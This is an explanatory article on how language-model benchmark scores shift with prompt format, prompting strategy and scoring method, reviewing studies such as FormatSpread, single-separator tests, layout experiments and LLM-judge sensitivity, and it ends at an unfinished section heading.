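# Prompt-format sensitivity of language models: few-shot, zero-shot and direct prompting, and whether fine-tuning removes it

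## What are few-shot, zero-shot and direct prompts, and what does it mean to be sensitive to them?

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model's test score to change when the same task is presented differently. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates an answer one token at a time, adding each chosen token to the text before predicting the next. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. To produce a score, they must choose how to lay out each question, whether to put solved examples before it, and whether to request reasoning before the answer.

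### One question, four prompts

Here is a small arithmetic question in four complete prompts.

| Prompt type | Full text |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | Pencils cost 40 cents for three. How much do twelve cost? (A) 120 cents (B) 160 cents (C) 480 cents. Reply with the letter only. |
| Few-shot direct | How many days are in three weeks? (A) 18 (B) 21 (C) 24. Answer: B. How many minutes are in a quarter of an hour? (A) 15 (B) 20 (C) 25. Answer: A. Pencils cost 40 cents for three. How much do twelve cost? (A) 120 cents (B) 160 cents (C) 480 cents. Answer: |
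| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Pencils cost 40 cents for three. How much do twelve cost? (A) 120 cents (B) 160 cents (C) 480 cents. Let's think step by step. |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | How many days are in three weeks? (A) 18 (B) 21 (C) 24. A week has 7 days, and 3 × 7 = 21. Answer: B. How many minutes are in a quarter of an hour? (A) 15 (B) 20 (C) 25. An hour has 60 minutes, and 60 ÷ 4 = 15. Answer: A. Pencils cost 40 cents for three. How much do twelve cost? (A) 120 cents (B) 160 cents (C) 480 cents. |

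"Zero-shot" and "few-shot" refer to whether the prompt contains solved examples, while "direct" and "chain-of-thought" refer to whether it calls for written reasoning before the answer. Either option in the first pair can be combined with either in the second. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) treats the two choices as independent and builds the combined prompt from examples, then the task, then a sentence that triggers reasoning. The trigger sentence is optional. The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt in the table has none, and only the worked examples show the model that reasoning should come first.

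The shot terminology comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which counted the demonstrations in the prompt (none, one, or typically 10 to 100) and left the model's weights unchanged. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues warn that people had also used "zero-shot" for methods that do show the model examples. The meaning of "chain of thought" has changed too. It was originally a kind of few-shot prompting, with worked solutions in the examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then got models to reason with no examples, using only the line "Let's think step by step", and renamed the original method "Few-shot-CoT" to distinguish the two.

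Papers still use these terms loosely. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared "zero-shot" with "few-shot" prompting, among other methods, on six datasets and found no method best on all of them. Their zero-shot prompts also told the model to return the answer without explanation; on one dataset it could write only "True" or "False". The few-shot prompts kept that instruction and added 100 to 300 examples. Both were therefore direct prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how examples affect a model that reasons first. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, use "zero-shot" for zero-shot direct prompts and plain "CoT" for zero-shot chain-of-thought. But on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, their "CoT" prompts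 still require the output to be the answer alone. Manik and Wang point this out, but a reader who saw only the column headings would mistake those scores for evidence about written reasoning.

A direct prompt does not guarantee an immediate answer, because many current models write out a block of reasoning first, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one such model, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, with a limit of 256 tokens per response. The reasoning used up the whole limit, the average answer length was zero tokens, and accuracy was 8.4%.

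### Format, wording and strategy

Going from one row of the table to another is a change of prompting strategy. Smaller changes leave the strategy alone.

A change of format alters only the surface of a prompt, such as replacing "(A)" with "[A]" or a comma with a line break. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined such changes precisely with a small grammar in which a prompt consists of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so they can differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization and the style of item labels. Sclar and colleagues also kept the solved examples and their order fixed, so only the format varied. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single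 character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates one example from the next.

A change of wording makes the same request in different words. For example, Kojima and colleagues ended their prompts with a short cue to get a final answer from the model, and they tried both a cue tailored to the type of answer and the plain "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, zero-shot accuracy was 12.7% with the tailored cue and 54.3% with the plain one.

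These three kinds of change call for different reactions. If scores change with the strategy, that may not be a defect, because solved examples carry information about the task and written reasoning gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer. But an answer shouldn't change because a colon was replaced with a dash. Wording falls between the two, since paraphrases seldom mean exactly the same thing. Published measurements often combine these kinds of change. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used twelve templates per benchmark that differ in instruction wording, in option labels (letters or numbers) and in how they request the response, so its "prompt sensitivity" covers both format and wording. Some choices, such as the order of the examples, fit none of the three categories. Verma shuffled the same five examples into five orders and found that Qwen3-8B's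 accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

### Two ways to score an answer

A model's output is text, or a set of probabilities over possible text, and somebody has to turn it into right or wrong.

One way to score a response is to let the model write and then extract the answer with a rule. For multiple choice, Kojima and colleagues took the first capital letter in the answer text. For arithmetic they took the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. The choice of rule can change the score considerably. Verma generated one set of answers to 1,319 grade-school maths problems and scored the same text with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases like "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a figure from the middle of the working. A second language model can also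 judge whether an answer matches, and Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring methods make models look more sensitive to prompts than they are.

The other method scores each allowed answer without having the model write one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the usual rule, which is to compute log P(aᵢ | x) for a prompt x and each allowed answer a₁ to aₖ, then take the answer with the highest value. If an answer has several tokens, its log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

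That sum penalises long answers. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.4 and another is two tokens with probability 0.5 each. The longer option has total probability 0.25 and loses. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does, makes the longer option win. Researchers can also choose what to score. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) used two versions. In the first, the model sees all the options, and each option's score is the probability of its letter. In the second, the model sees only the question, and the score comes from the full text of each option.

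Scoring by probability needs no parsing and always returns one of the allowed answers. But it reads the answer immediately after the prompt, which suits direct prompts but not chain-of-thought prompts, where the model has to write its reasoning first. It also needs access to the probabilities, which companies with closed models may not give. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore ranks probabilities for open-weight models and extracts written answers from closed ones, so a gap between the two groups could come partly from the scoring.

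Such a gap is often small but can be large. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Verma measured one model at 77.2% (zero-shot) and 75.2% (five-shot) by extraction, and at 75.8% by five-shot probability scoring. Verma then wrapped the question in a chat template, the markup that surrounds a user's message in a chat product, and read off the probability of the answer letter at the first position after it. The score dropped to 21.1%, about what guessing would give, because the letter did not reliably come first under that template. The same mismatch lowered a Llama model's score by 12.6 points and a Mistral model's by 1.6. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a similar pattern in an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, where the choice between probabilities and written answers affected eight of ten models, by a median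 of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9.

The agreement between the two scoring methods may also depend on training, which complicates before-and-after comparisons. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) reports that the two diverge systematically with model size and post-training. Its probability method ranks declarative statements made from the questions, whereas the usual one ranks answer letters, so the result may not carry over. Still, if a researcher scores an untuned model by probabilities and the tuned version by written answers, the difference between their scores reflects both the tuning and the change in scoring method.

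### Spread, standard deviation and Kendall's tau

Suppose a model has accuracies A₁ to Aₙ under n prompts for the same task. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and it describes how far a typical prompt's accuracy is from the mean. The two can give quite different impressions. When Su and colleagues tried 30 separator characters on GPT-4o, the spread was 45.6 points and the standard deviation 8.8, around a mean of 69.3. Most separators gave similar accuracy, but the worst gave far lower accuracy.

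Spread also depends on the number of prompts tried, since adding more can raise it but never lower it. Sclar and colleagues therefore call their figures from ten sampled formats a lower bound. For the same reason, a spread over ten formats is not comparable with a spread over a hundred. Sensitivity can also be measured by something other than accuracy. *POSIX* (2024) proposes an index that compares prompts with the same intent and measures, among other things, how much the probability of a given response changes between them.

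Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree on the order of items, which nothing above does. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n items. The following invented example has three strategies and two tasks.

| Strategy | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
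|---|---|---|
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 80% | 66% |
| Few-shot direct | 74% | 60% |
| Zero-shot direct | 70% | 63% |

Few-shot chain-of-thought beats both direct prompts on both tasks, so two of the three pairs of prompts keep the same order. The order of the third pair, the two direct prompts, reverses between tasks. Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

With only three items and no ties, tau can take just four values (1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1), so swapping one pair changes it a lot. The swap might also be due to chance. On a test of 200 questions, the size Krazius and colleagues used, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 3-point gap on Task 2 would be weak evidence of a real difference. Papers also report different statistics. Berriche and colleagues use tau-b, a version of Kendall's measure that allows for ties. Hua and colleagues use Spearman's correlation,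 which is based on the size of the shifts in rank and would give 0.5 for the rankings above. The same arithmetic can compare rankings of strategies on two tasks, as here, or rankings of models under two prompts, but these comparisons measure different things.

### How a model gets from raw text to a finished assistant

Whether sensitivity outlasts training depends on which training one means. Developers usually apply it in this order.

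Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token across a large body of text. This produces a base model, which treats an instruction as a passage to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a base model doing this beside a tuned model that follows the instruction.

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, each paired with a response the developer wants. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on prompts paired with desired responses. A developer can also use SFT on a single task.

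Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which is marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these marks, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

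Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program instead of human taste to judge responses, such as a unit test or an exact match with a known result. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes this from preference training, which uses a learned judge. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used method in which the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training favours those with higher rewards than the rest of the group.

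Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything after pretraining. These later stages have a customary order, but it can vary. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with every stage open to inspection. The main models went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn, but one variant went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The team also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in a late phase of base training. Such a "base" model has already been trained on instructions, so comparing it with its tuned version understates how much instruction data matters overall.

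### Three claims that people run together

The statement "models are sensitive to prompts" can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that scores vary with the prompt, that rankings do, or that training does not remove one of these effects.

The spread or standard deviation of a single model's scores is enough to test whether they vary with prompt format. Scores can vary without changing how models rank against each other. If three models score 80, 70 and 60 under one format and 70, 60 and 50 under another, every model has lost 10 points, but tau between the two rankings is still 1.

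Rankings compare several models or several prompting strategies, and they can change even when scores barely vary. If three models score 71, 70 and 69 with one prompt format and 69, 70 and 71 with another, their ranking reverses (a tau of −1), though no model's score changes by more than 2 points. Manik and Wang report that prompting changes the ranking of real models instead of shifting all their scores equally.

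To show that prompt sensitivity survives training, researchers have to measure it before and after on the same model, with the same prompts and scoring. Su and colleagues found sensitivity in a tuned model, which shows that training did not remove all of it, but not how much there was before. Scores and rankings also have to be checked separately. Training could cut every model's spread across prompts from 20 points to 5 but also pull the models' averages to within 2 points of one another, so that their ranking depends on the prompt as much as before.

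## How far do scores move when only the form of the prompt changes?

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point gap between two prompt formats for a single task on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Later papers quote this figure, but it is the maximum. The median spread in the same experiments was 7.5 points, and the models are now several generations old.

### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst format

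Sclar and colleagues chose 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with human-written instructions, all with a short list of allowed answers. Their tool, FormatSpread, starts from the format a person wrote for the task and generates equivalent formats by replacing parts of it with options from fixed lists. For example, capitalization has four options, and the numbering of answer choices has six, including digits, capital letters and Roman numerals. A few rules exclude layouts that nobody would write. If the labels change from A and B to I and II, the tool changes the instruction to match.

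Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model calls per task. FormatSpread avoids most of them by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the goal is to find the best of many options without wasting trials on the bad ones. If the model answers S of N questions correctly with a given format, FormatSpread describes that format's unknown accuracy with the distribution Beta(α + S, β + N − S), where α and β encode a starting guess based on the original format. In each round, it draws a random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's S and N. It tests promising formats more often, but a format with few tests has a wide distribution and so is still sometimes chosen.

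Half the calls go to finding the best format this way and half to finding the worst. With 51,200 calls, the estimated spread came within 1 point of the true spread for the sampled formats, while dividing the calls equally among formats came within 4 points.

Accuracy varies too irregularly between similar formats for a simpler search that starts from one format and improves it a step at a time. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change. If similar formats had similar accuracy, accuracy would usually rise or fall steadily along a chain. It did so in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, close to the 33.3% expected from a random order.

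### Typical and extreme spreads

The median spread of 7.5 points comes from ten random formats per task, pooled over models and over prompts with one or five solved examples. But a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and several had spreads above 70.

Chance could explain part of a 7.5-point spread, but not the largest spreads. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the best of ten equally good formats would beat the worst by about 4 points on average if their errors were independent. Because all the formats are tested on the same questions, the gap expected from chance is smaller than that.

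Testing more formats produced larger extremes. With 320 formats and one solved example, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5, a closed model from OpenAI, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Across 500 formats per task, Sclar and colleagues found a median standard deviation in accuracy of about 4 points. A format picked at random will usually score fairly near the task's average, but occasionally far below it.

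A single formatting change can move accuracy by 78 percentage points. Sclar and colleagues tested a model on identifying the type of stereotype in a short passage, with four possible answers. Accuracy was 4.3% when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons probably biased the model towards a wrong label rather than leaving it unable to read the passage. Those figures come from ranking the probabilities of the allowed answers. When the researchers instead checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer, accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them.

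Some parts of a format affect scores more than others, but none predicts them reliably. Separators and numbering styles had the largest individual effects. Capitalization almost never predicted accuracy across a task's formats, yet on one task changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case added 10 points.

How well a format works on one model does not reliably predict how well it works on another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B for 57.5% of pairs and on Falcon-7B for 55.9%, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the format can also reverse which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format about 14% of the time.

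Sclar and colleagues found that format sensitivity persisted with a larger model, more examples or instruction tuning. With five examples instead of one, a quarter of tasks on LLaMA-2-70B still had spreads of 31 points or more. The direct evidence on instruction tuning is thin because it comes from one pair of models, Falcon-7B and its tuned version.

### One character between the examples

Besides GPT-4o, Su and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They tried 30 separators between examples, including the usual line break, commas, question marks and hash signs. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. The table gives the spread of scores in points.

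| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

How far a score moves depends at least as much on the benchmark as on the model. Qwen's score hardly moved on ARC-Challenge but moved by more than 20 points on MMLU. On CommonsenseQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was less stable than the small one.

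Two characters account for much of GPT-4o's wide spread on MMLU. Its accuracy was 33.0% with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 characters. The exclamation mark gave the best MMLU score on three of the four open models but the third-lowest on GPT-4o.

In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results for the three smaller models, Qwen led with most characters and Gemma with several, including the line break, but Llama-3.1-8B never came first. These results show that the choice of character can change which model leads, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the right character can put any model in the lead.

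Format sensitivity also remained when the number of examples rose from two to ten on Banking77, a set of customer questions to sort by topic. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. The researchers had replaced the topic names with codes such as "class_00", so the model could learn the labels only from the examples.

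One remedy, adding a line to the prompt that named the separator, raised average accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8% for the large Llama and from 29.9% to 57.8% for the small one. It reduced sensitivity only in the large model, whose spread fell from 40 points to about 18. The small model's spread rose from 29 to 46 because accuracy improved a great deal with most separators but barely with the underscore.

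### Whole layouts, long prompts and newer models

In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same content in plain text, Markdown (a simple markup with headings and bullets), and the data formats JSON and YAML. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. GPT-4 scored higher with Markdown than with JSON, by 81.3% to 77.8% in one version.

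The same GPT-4 version solved 76.2% of the programming problems in HumanEval when the prompts were in plain text and 22.0% when they were in JSON. A problem counts as solved only if the program runs and passes its tests, so the drop may partly reflect how the model wrapped its code. GPT-4-turbo, the newest model that He et al. tested, was the most robust, though its score for translating C# code into Java still varied by 15 points across prompt formats.

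Two benchmarks test a wider range of changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies typos, paraphrases, padding and other changes that don't affect the correct answer, and reports that performance worsens as more changes of a given type are added. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) runs four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks with five families of "wrapper", text around the question that is meant to change only the form of the output. Across 140,000 responses, sensitivity differed sharply between models.

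*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) covers the most recent large models in this group of studies: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the facts from training. Eliav then presented the same facts as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables, in prompts of nominally 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, followed by questions such as what a system's star is called.

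Up to 64,000 tokens, format made almost no difference, and every model was within one or two questions of a perfect score in every format. At 128,000 tokens, near its limit, Claude Haiku answered 38.3% correctly from plain text and between 82% and 87% from the other three formats. The plain version was the shortest, so length can't explain its lower score. Claude Sonnet 5 was less affected, and in the opposite direction. At 512,000 tokens, it scored highest with plain text, at 86.7%, compared with 66.7% for both Markdown and prose. About three-quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers with Markdown were statements that it had insufficient information.

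Each of these percentages is based on 60 answers, from 20 questions asked three times each. Gemini's gaps of 5 and 7 points at the two longest lengths mean little because they are differences of only three or four answers, while Haiku's gap of 48 points is a difference of 29.

In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow while writing a short essay. By 80 rules, almost no response obeyed all of them in any format. The share of individual rules that the models obeyed usually differed by less than 3 percentage points between Markdown and plain text. Gemini showed larger differences when the rules were given as prose or a table. With 40 rules in prose, the share it obeyed was 18 percentage points lower than with plain text, and many of the affected replies contained a fragment of the model's internal checking instead of the essay.

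These results suggest that layout can have almost no effect on strong recent models when the task is easy for them, but that these models can still fail in one layout when a prompt pushes them near a limit. Because scores near 100% leave little room for spread, the results don't show how layout affects the same models on difficult short questions, where FormatSpread and the single-character test found their largest effects. Eliav also switched off extended reasoning in the two Qwen models, so the experiments don't show whether reasoning before answering makes them less sensitive to layout.

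### The argument that scoring causes the spread

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A model may give the same correct answer under two prompts but phrase it differently, and a rigid rule accepts only one version. Word-overlap scoring, for instance, gives "Fifty years" half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". Probability scoring can fail similarly if the prompt leads the model to begin its reply with something other than an option letter.

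To test this, they ran seven instruction-tuned models with their twelve templates on six benchmarks. Four models were open (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three were closed (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other three required written answers about stories, mathematics and short facts. The researchers scored the open models' multiple-choice answers by probability. They then had each model write its answer and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether it matched the reference. On the story and mathematics questions, they compared the judge's scores with those from conventional scoring rules.

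On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over twelve templates; 1.7 would fit.) The judge also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between pairs of templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

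Hua and colleagues scored the mathematics questions with rule-based software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as with Gemini as the judge. So the problem lies in rules that miss correct answers, and using a language model is only one way to fix it.

They repeated the comparison on two models from 2023, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the first Mistral-7B-Instruct, to check whether newer models had become less sensitive to the template. When the judge scored the answers, Llama's standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Mistral's standard deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. The older models were already fairly steady, at least on these prompts.

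### Which results the scoring argument explains

Sclar and colleagues' data partly support it. When they required the output to begin with the right answer, median spreads were between 12 and 28 points depending on the model, well above the 7.5 they found with probabilities. Many of the lost points came from replies that matched none of the allowed answers. In the Falcon models, a format's accuracy correlated with its share of valid answers at above 0.93. *Format Sensitivity Index* similarly reports for 2026 that differences in how often a program could parse the reply account for much of the difference in accuracy.

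The argument also fits the single-character results. Su and colleagues put the examples and the question into a chat message and apparently scored the open models by probability. Verma's experiments with chat templates showed that this combination can badly mismeasure a model. For GPT-4o, Su and colleagues extracted a letter from the replies with a pattern-matching rule, after the first rule they tried failed to parse them.

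Hua and colleagues also tested two of these models and got much higher scores. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 42% and 48% in the single-character test but averaged 83% with a judge. Gemma-2-9B scored between 59% and 70% in the single-character test and averaged 90% with a judge. The prompts differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a method that misses nearly half of a model's correct answers could easily miss more with one separator than with another.

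The original FormatSpread results are harder to explain by the scoring method. Five of Hua and colleagues' twelve multiple-choice templates tell the model to answer with a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction won't begin with the letter, so the letter's probability right after the prompt is a poor guide to its answer. The prompts of Sclar and colleagues contained solved examples in which the answer came directly after its field label, and most of their models were base models, which continue such patterns. Probability scoring suits such prompts much better, yet the 76-point spread appeared there. Settling this would require rerunning those formats on the same base models and judging the written answers. The check on older models didn't do this, since it used chat versions and different templates.

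The multiple-choice comparison is also ambiguous. Using a judge instead of first-token probabilities changes two things, because the model now writes a reply and the scoring is more lenient. Writing a reply may itself make the answer more stable, for example by letting the model complete the phrase the template asks for. If so, the sensitivity of the first-token probabilities is a real property of the model, though few chatbot users would notice it.

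Hua and colleagues still found some sensitivity to the template when people marked the answers. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Overall, 73% of questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA Diamond it was 52%, so for nearly half of the hardest questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The researchers present these figures as evidence of stability, and agreement across all twelve templates is a strict test. They also had the models choose the most likely token at every step, which largely rules out random sampling as the cause of the changes.

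A steady average can hide changes in individual answers. If switching templates makes a model get ten more questions right but ten others wrong, its score stays the same. That may not matter for a leaderboard, but it matters to someone who asks a question only once. Rankings on GPQA Diamond also stayed unsettled. Among the four open models, using the judge raised the average correlation between templates from 0.15 to only 0.50.

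Lenient scoring also doesn't help when the reply has to take a particular form. If a program has to read a model's output, a correct answer it can't parse is a failure, and a prompt format that causes such failures is worse. The Gemini replies that left out the essays are a clearer case, because no judge could have found a correct answer in those replies.

### Are the judges sensitive too?

When a language model grades answers, its own sensitivity to wording affects the scores. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models 880 items, each under two instructions meant to ask for the same decision. In one pair, the judge had to decide whether a statement was "factually correct" under one instruction and "accurate" under the other. A judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so they also repeated each prompt unchanged. They then subtracted the rate of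 agreement between repeats from the rate of agreement between the two wordings. A negative result means that rewording changes verdicts more often than repetition does.

Agreement fell by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It fell by 5.7 points for factual statements, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the drops for coherence and factual statements clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold they had set for a meaningful effect. Much of the coherence drop came from having five possible ratings, and it shrank to 7.4 points when they merged the ratings into high and low.

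A judge that often contradicts itself when the same prompt is repeated can look insensitive to wording, because its agreement is already low and has little room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results from judges whose repeats agreed less than 90% of the time. They did not have anyone independently check that the paired instructions mean the same thing, so some of the measured instability could reflect real differences in meaning.

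This probably does little to weaken the case for judging answers with a model. Hua and colleagues used their judge to compare an answer with a reference, which is easier than rating coherence and was not one of the four tasks. Their judge agreed closely with the human majority overall, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92, although this fell to 0.67 on the story questions, where the humans also disagreed more. They kept the judge's instruction fixed within each benchmark, so sensitivity to that instruction could not by itself have created or hidden a difference between the templates, though a different instruction might have raised or lowered all twelve scores together.

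A judge's scores can still depend on the style of the answers. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, most results barely changed, but the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's own score across templates fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. Most of that 2.0-point variation therefore seems to have come from the judge.

The factual-statement task in *JudgeSense* is also one of the few tests of recent models on short questions, since judging a statement true or false is much like answering a quiz question. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its answer for 4.0% of statements when the wording changed and for 1.0% when the same prompt was repeated. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so for 2.4% and 0.8%, and the much older Llama-3-8B for 11.6% and 0.2%. Bellibatlu and colleagues caution against reading a trend into such differences, because newer models also differ in family, size and training. They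 tested no OpenAI models.

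## Is any prompting strategy best on every task?

When researchers compare several prompting strategies, the best one usually varies by task. Some of these differences are large and consistent, but others depend on a handful of questions or on how the researchers extracted the answers.

### The winner changes between tasks

Krazius and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 200 test questions from each of six datasets and tried four prompting methods, all with direct prompts. The first two were zero-shot prompting and few-shot prompting with a fixed set of examples. The third was also few-shot, but a search system picked the five stored examples most similar to each question. In the fourth, the model rewrote its own instruction over up to three rounds after seeing questions it had got wrong.

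| Dataset | Zero-shot | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | 54.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% | 56.0% |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 78.0% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Navigate (spatial reasoning) | 66.5% | 71.5% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions on a passage) | 90.0% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 77.5% | 78.0% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
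| Fact Checker | 80.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 81.5% |

Krazius and colleagues ran every method except zero-shot prompting with 100, 200 and 300 examples, and the table shows the best of the three results. Zero-shot prompting did best on BoolQ, the rewritten instruction on Social IQA, and fixed examples on Navigate. Retrieved examples did best on arithmetic and logical fallacies, and tied with fixed examples on Fact Checker.

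More examples did not reliably help. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.5% as the number of fixed examples grew from 100 to 300. But when examples were retrieved from a pool, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 66.0% as the pool grew from 100 to 300.

Manik and Wang compared three strategies on seven open reasoning models, including two Qwen3 models and three from Google's Gemma 4 family. The first prompt contained only the question, the second added the cue "Let's think step by step", and the third added both the cue and three or four worked examples. All three strategies had the same rules for replies, which allowed at most four short steps of reasoning on the two maths benchmarks and only a single letter on the two multiple-choice ones.

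The table shows two of the Gemma models. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. Manik and Wang used the three easiest levels of MATH.

| Model | Benchmark | Zero-shot | With the cue | With cue and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | ARC-Challenge | 94.5% | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | GSM8K | 79.4% | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | MATH | 69.3% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
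| Gemma-4-26B | TruthfulQA | 60.2% | 41.8% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | ARC-Challenge | 89.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K | 79.0% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH | 63.0% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | TruthfulQA | 60.4% | 42.2% | 69.0% |

For the larger Gemma, the three strategies rank in the same order on both maths benchmarks (Kendall's tau = 1). Between GSM8K and TruthfulQA, tau is −0.33, because few-shot prompting ranks last on GSM8K and first on TruthfulQA. The order also differs between models, since few-shot prompting scored 12 points below zero-shot on MATH for the larger Gemma but 6 points above it for the smaller one.

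The larger model may have done worse on maths with examples because some of its replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Manik and Wang capped replies at 512 tokens, and the model's average time per GSM8K answer rose from 8.9 seconds with the zero-shot prompt to 14.3 seconds with examples, which suggests that its replies got longer.

On TruthfulQA, the cue alone cost both Gemma models 18 points compared with the zero-shot prompt, probably because it conflicts with the single-letter rule.

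### Do worked examples still help?

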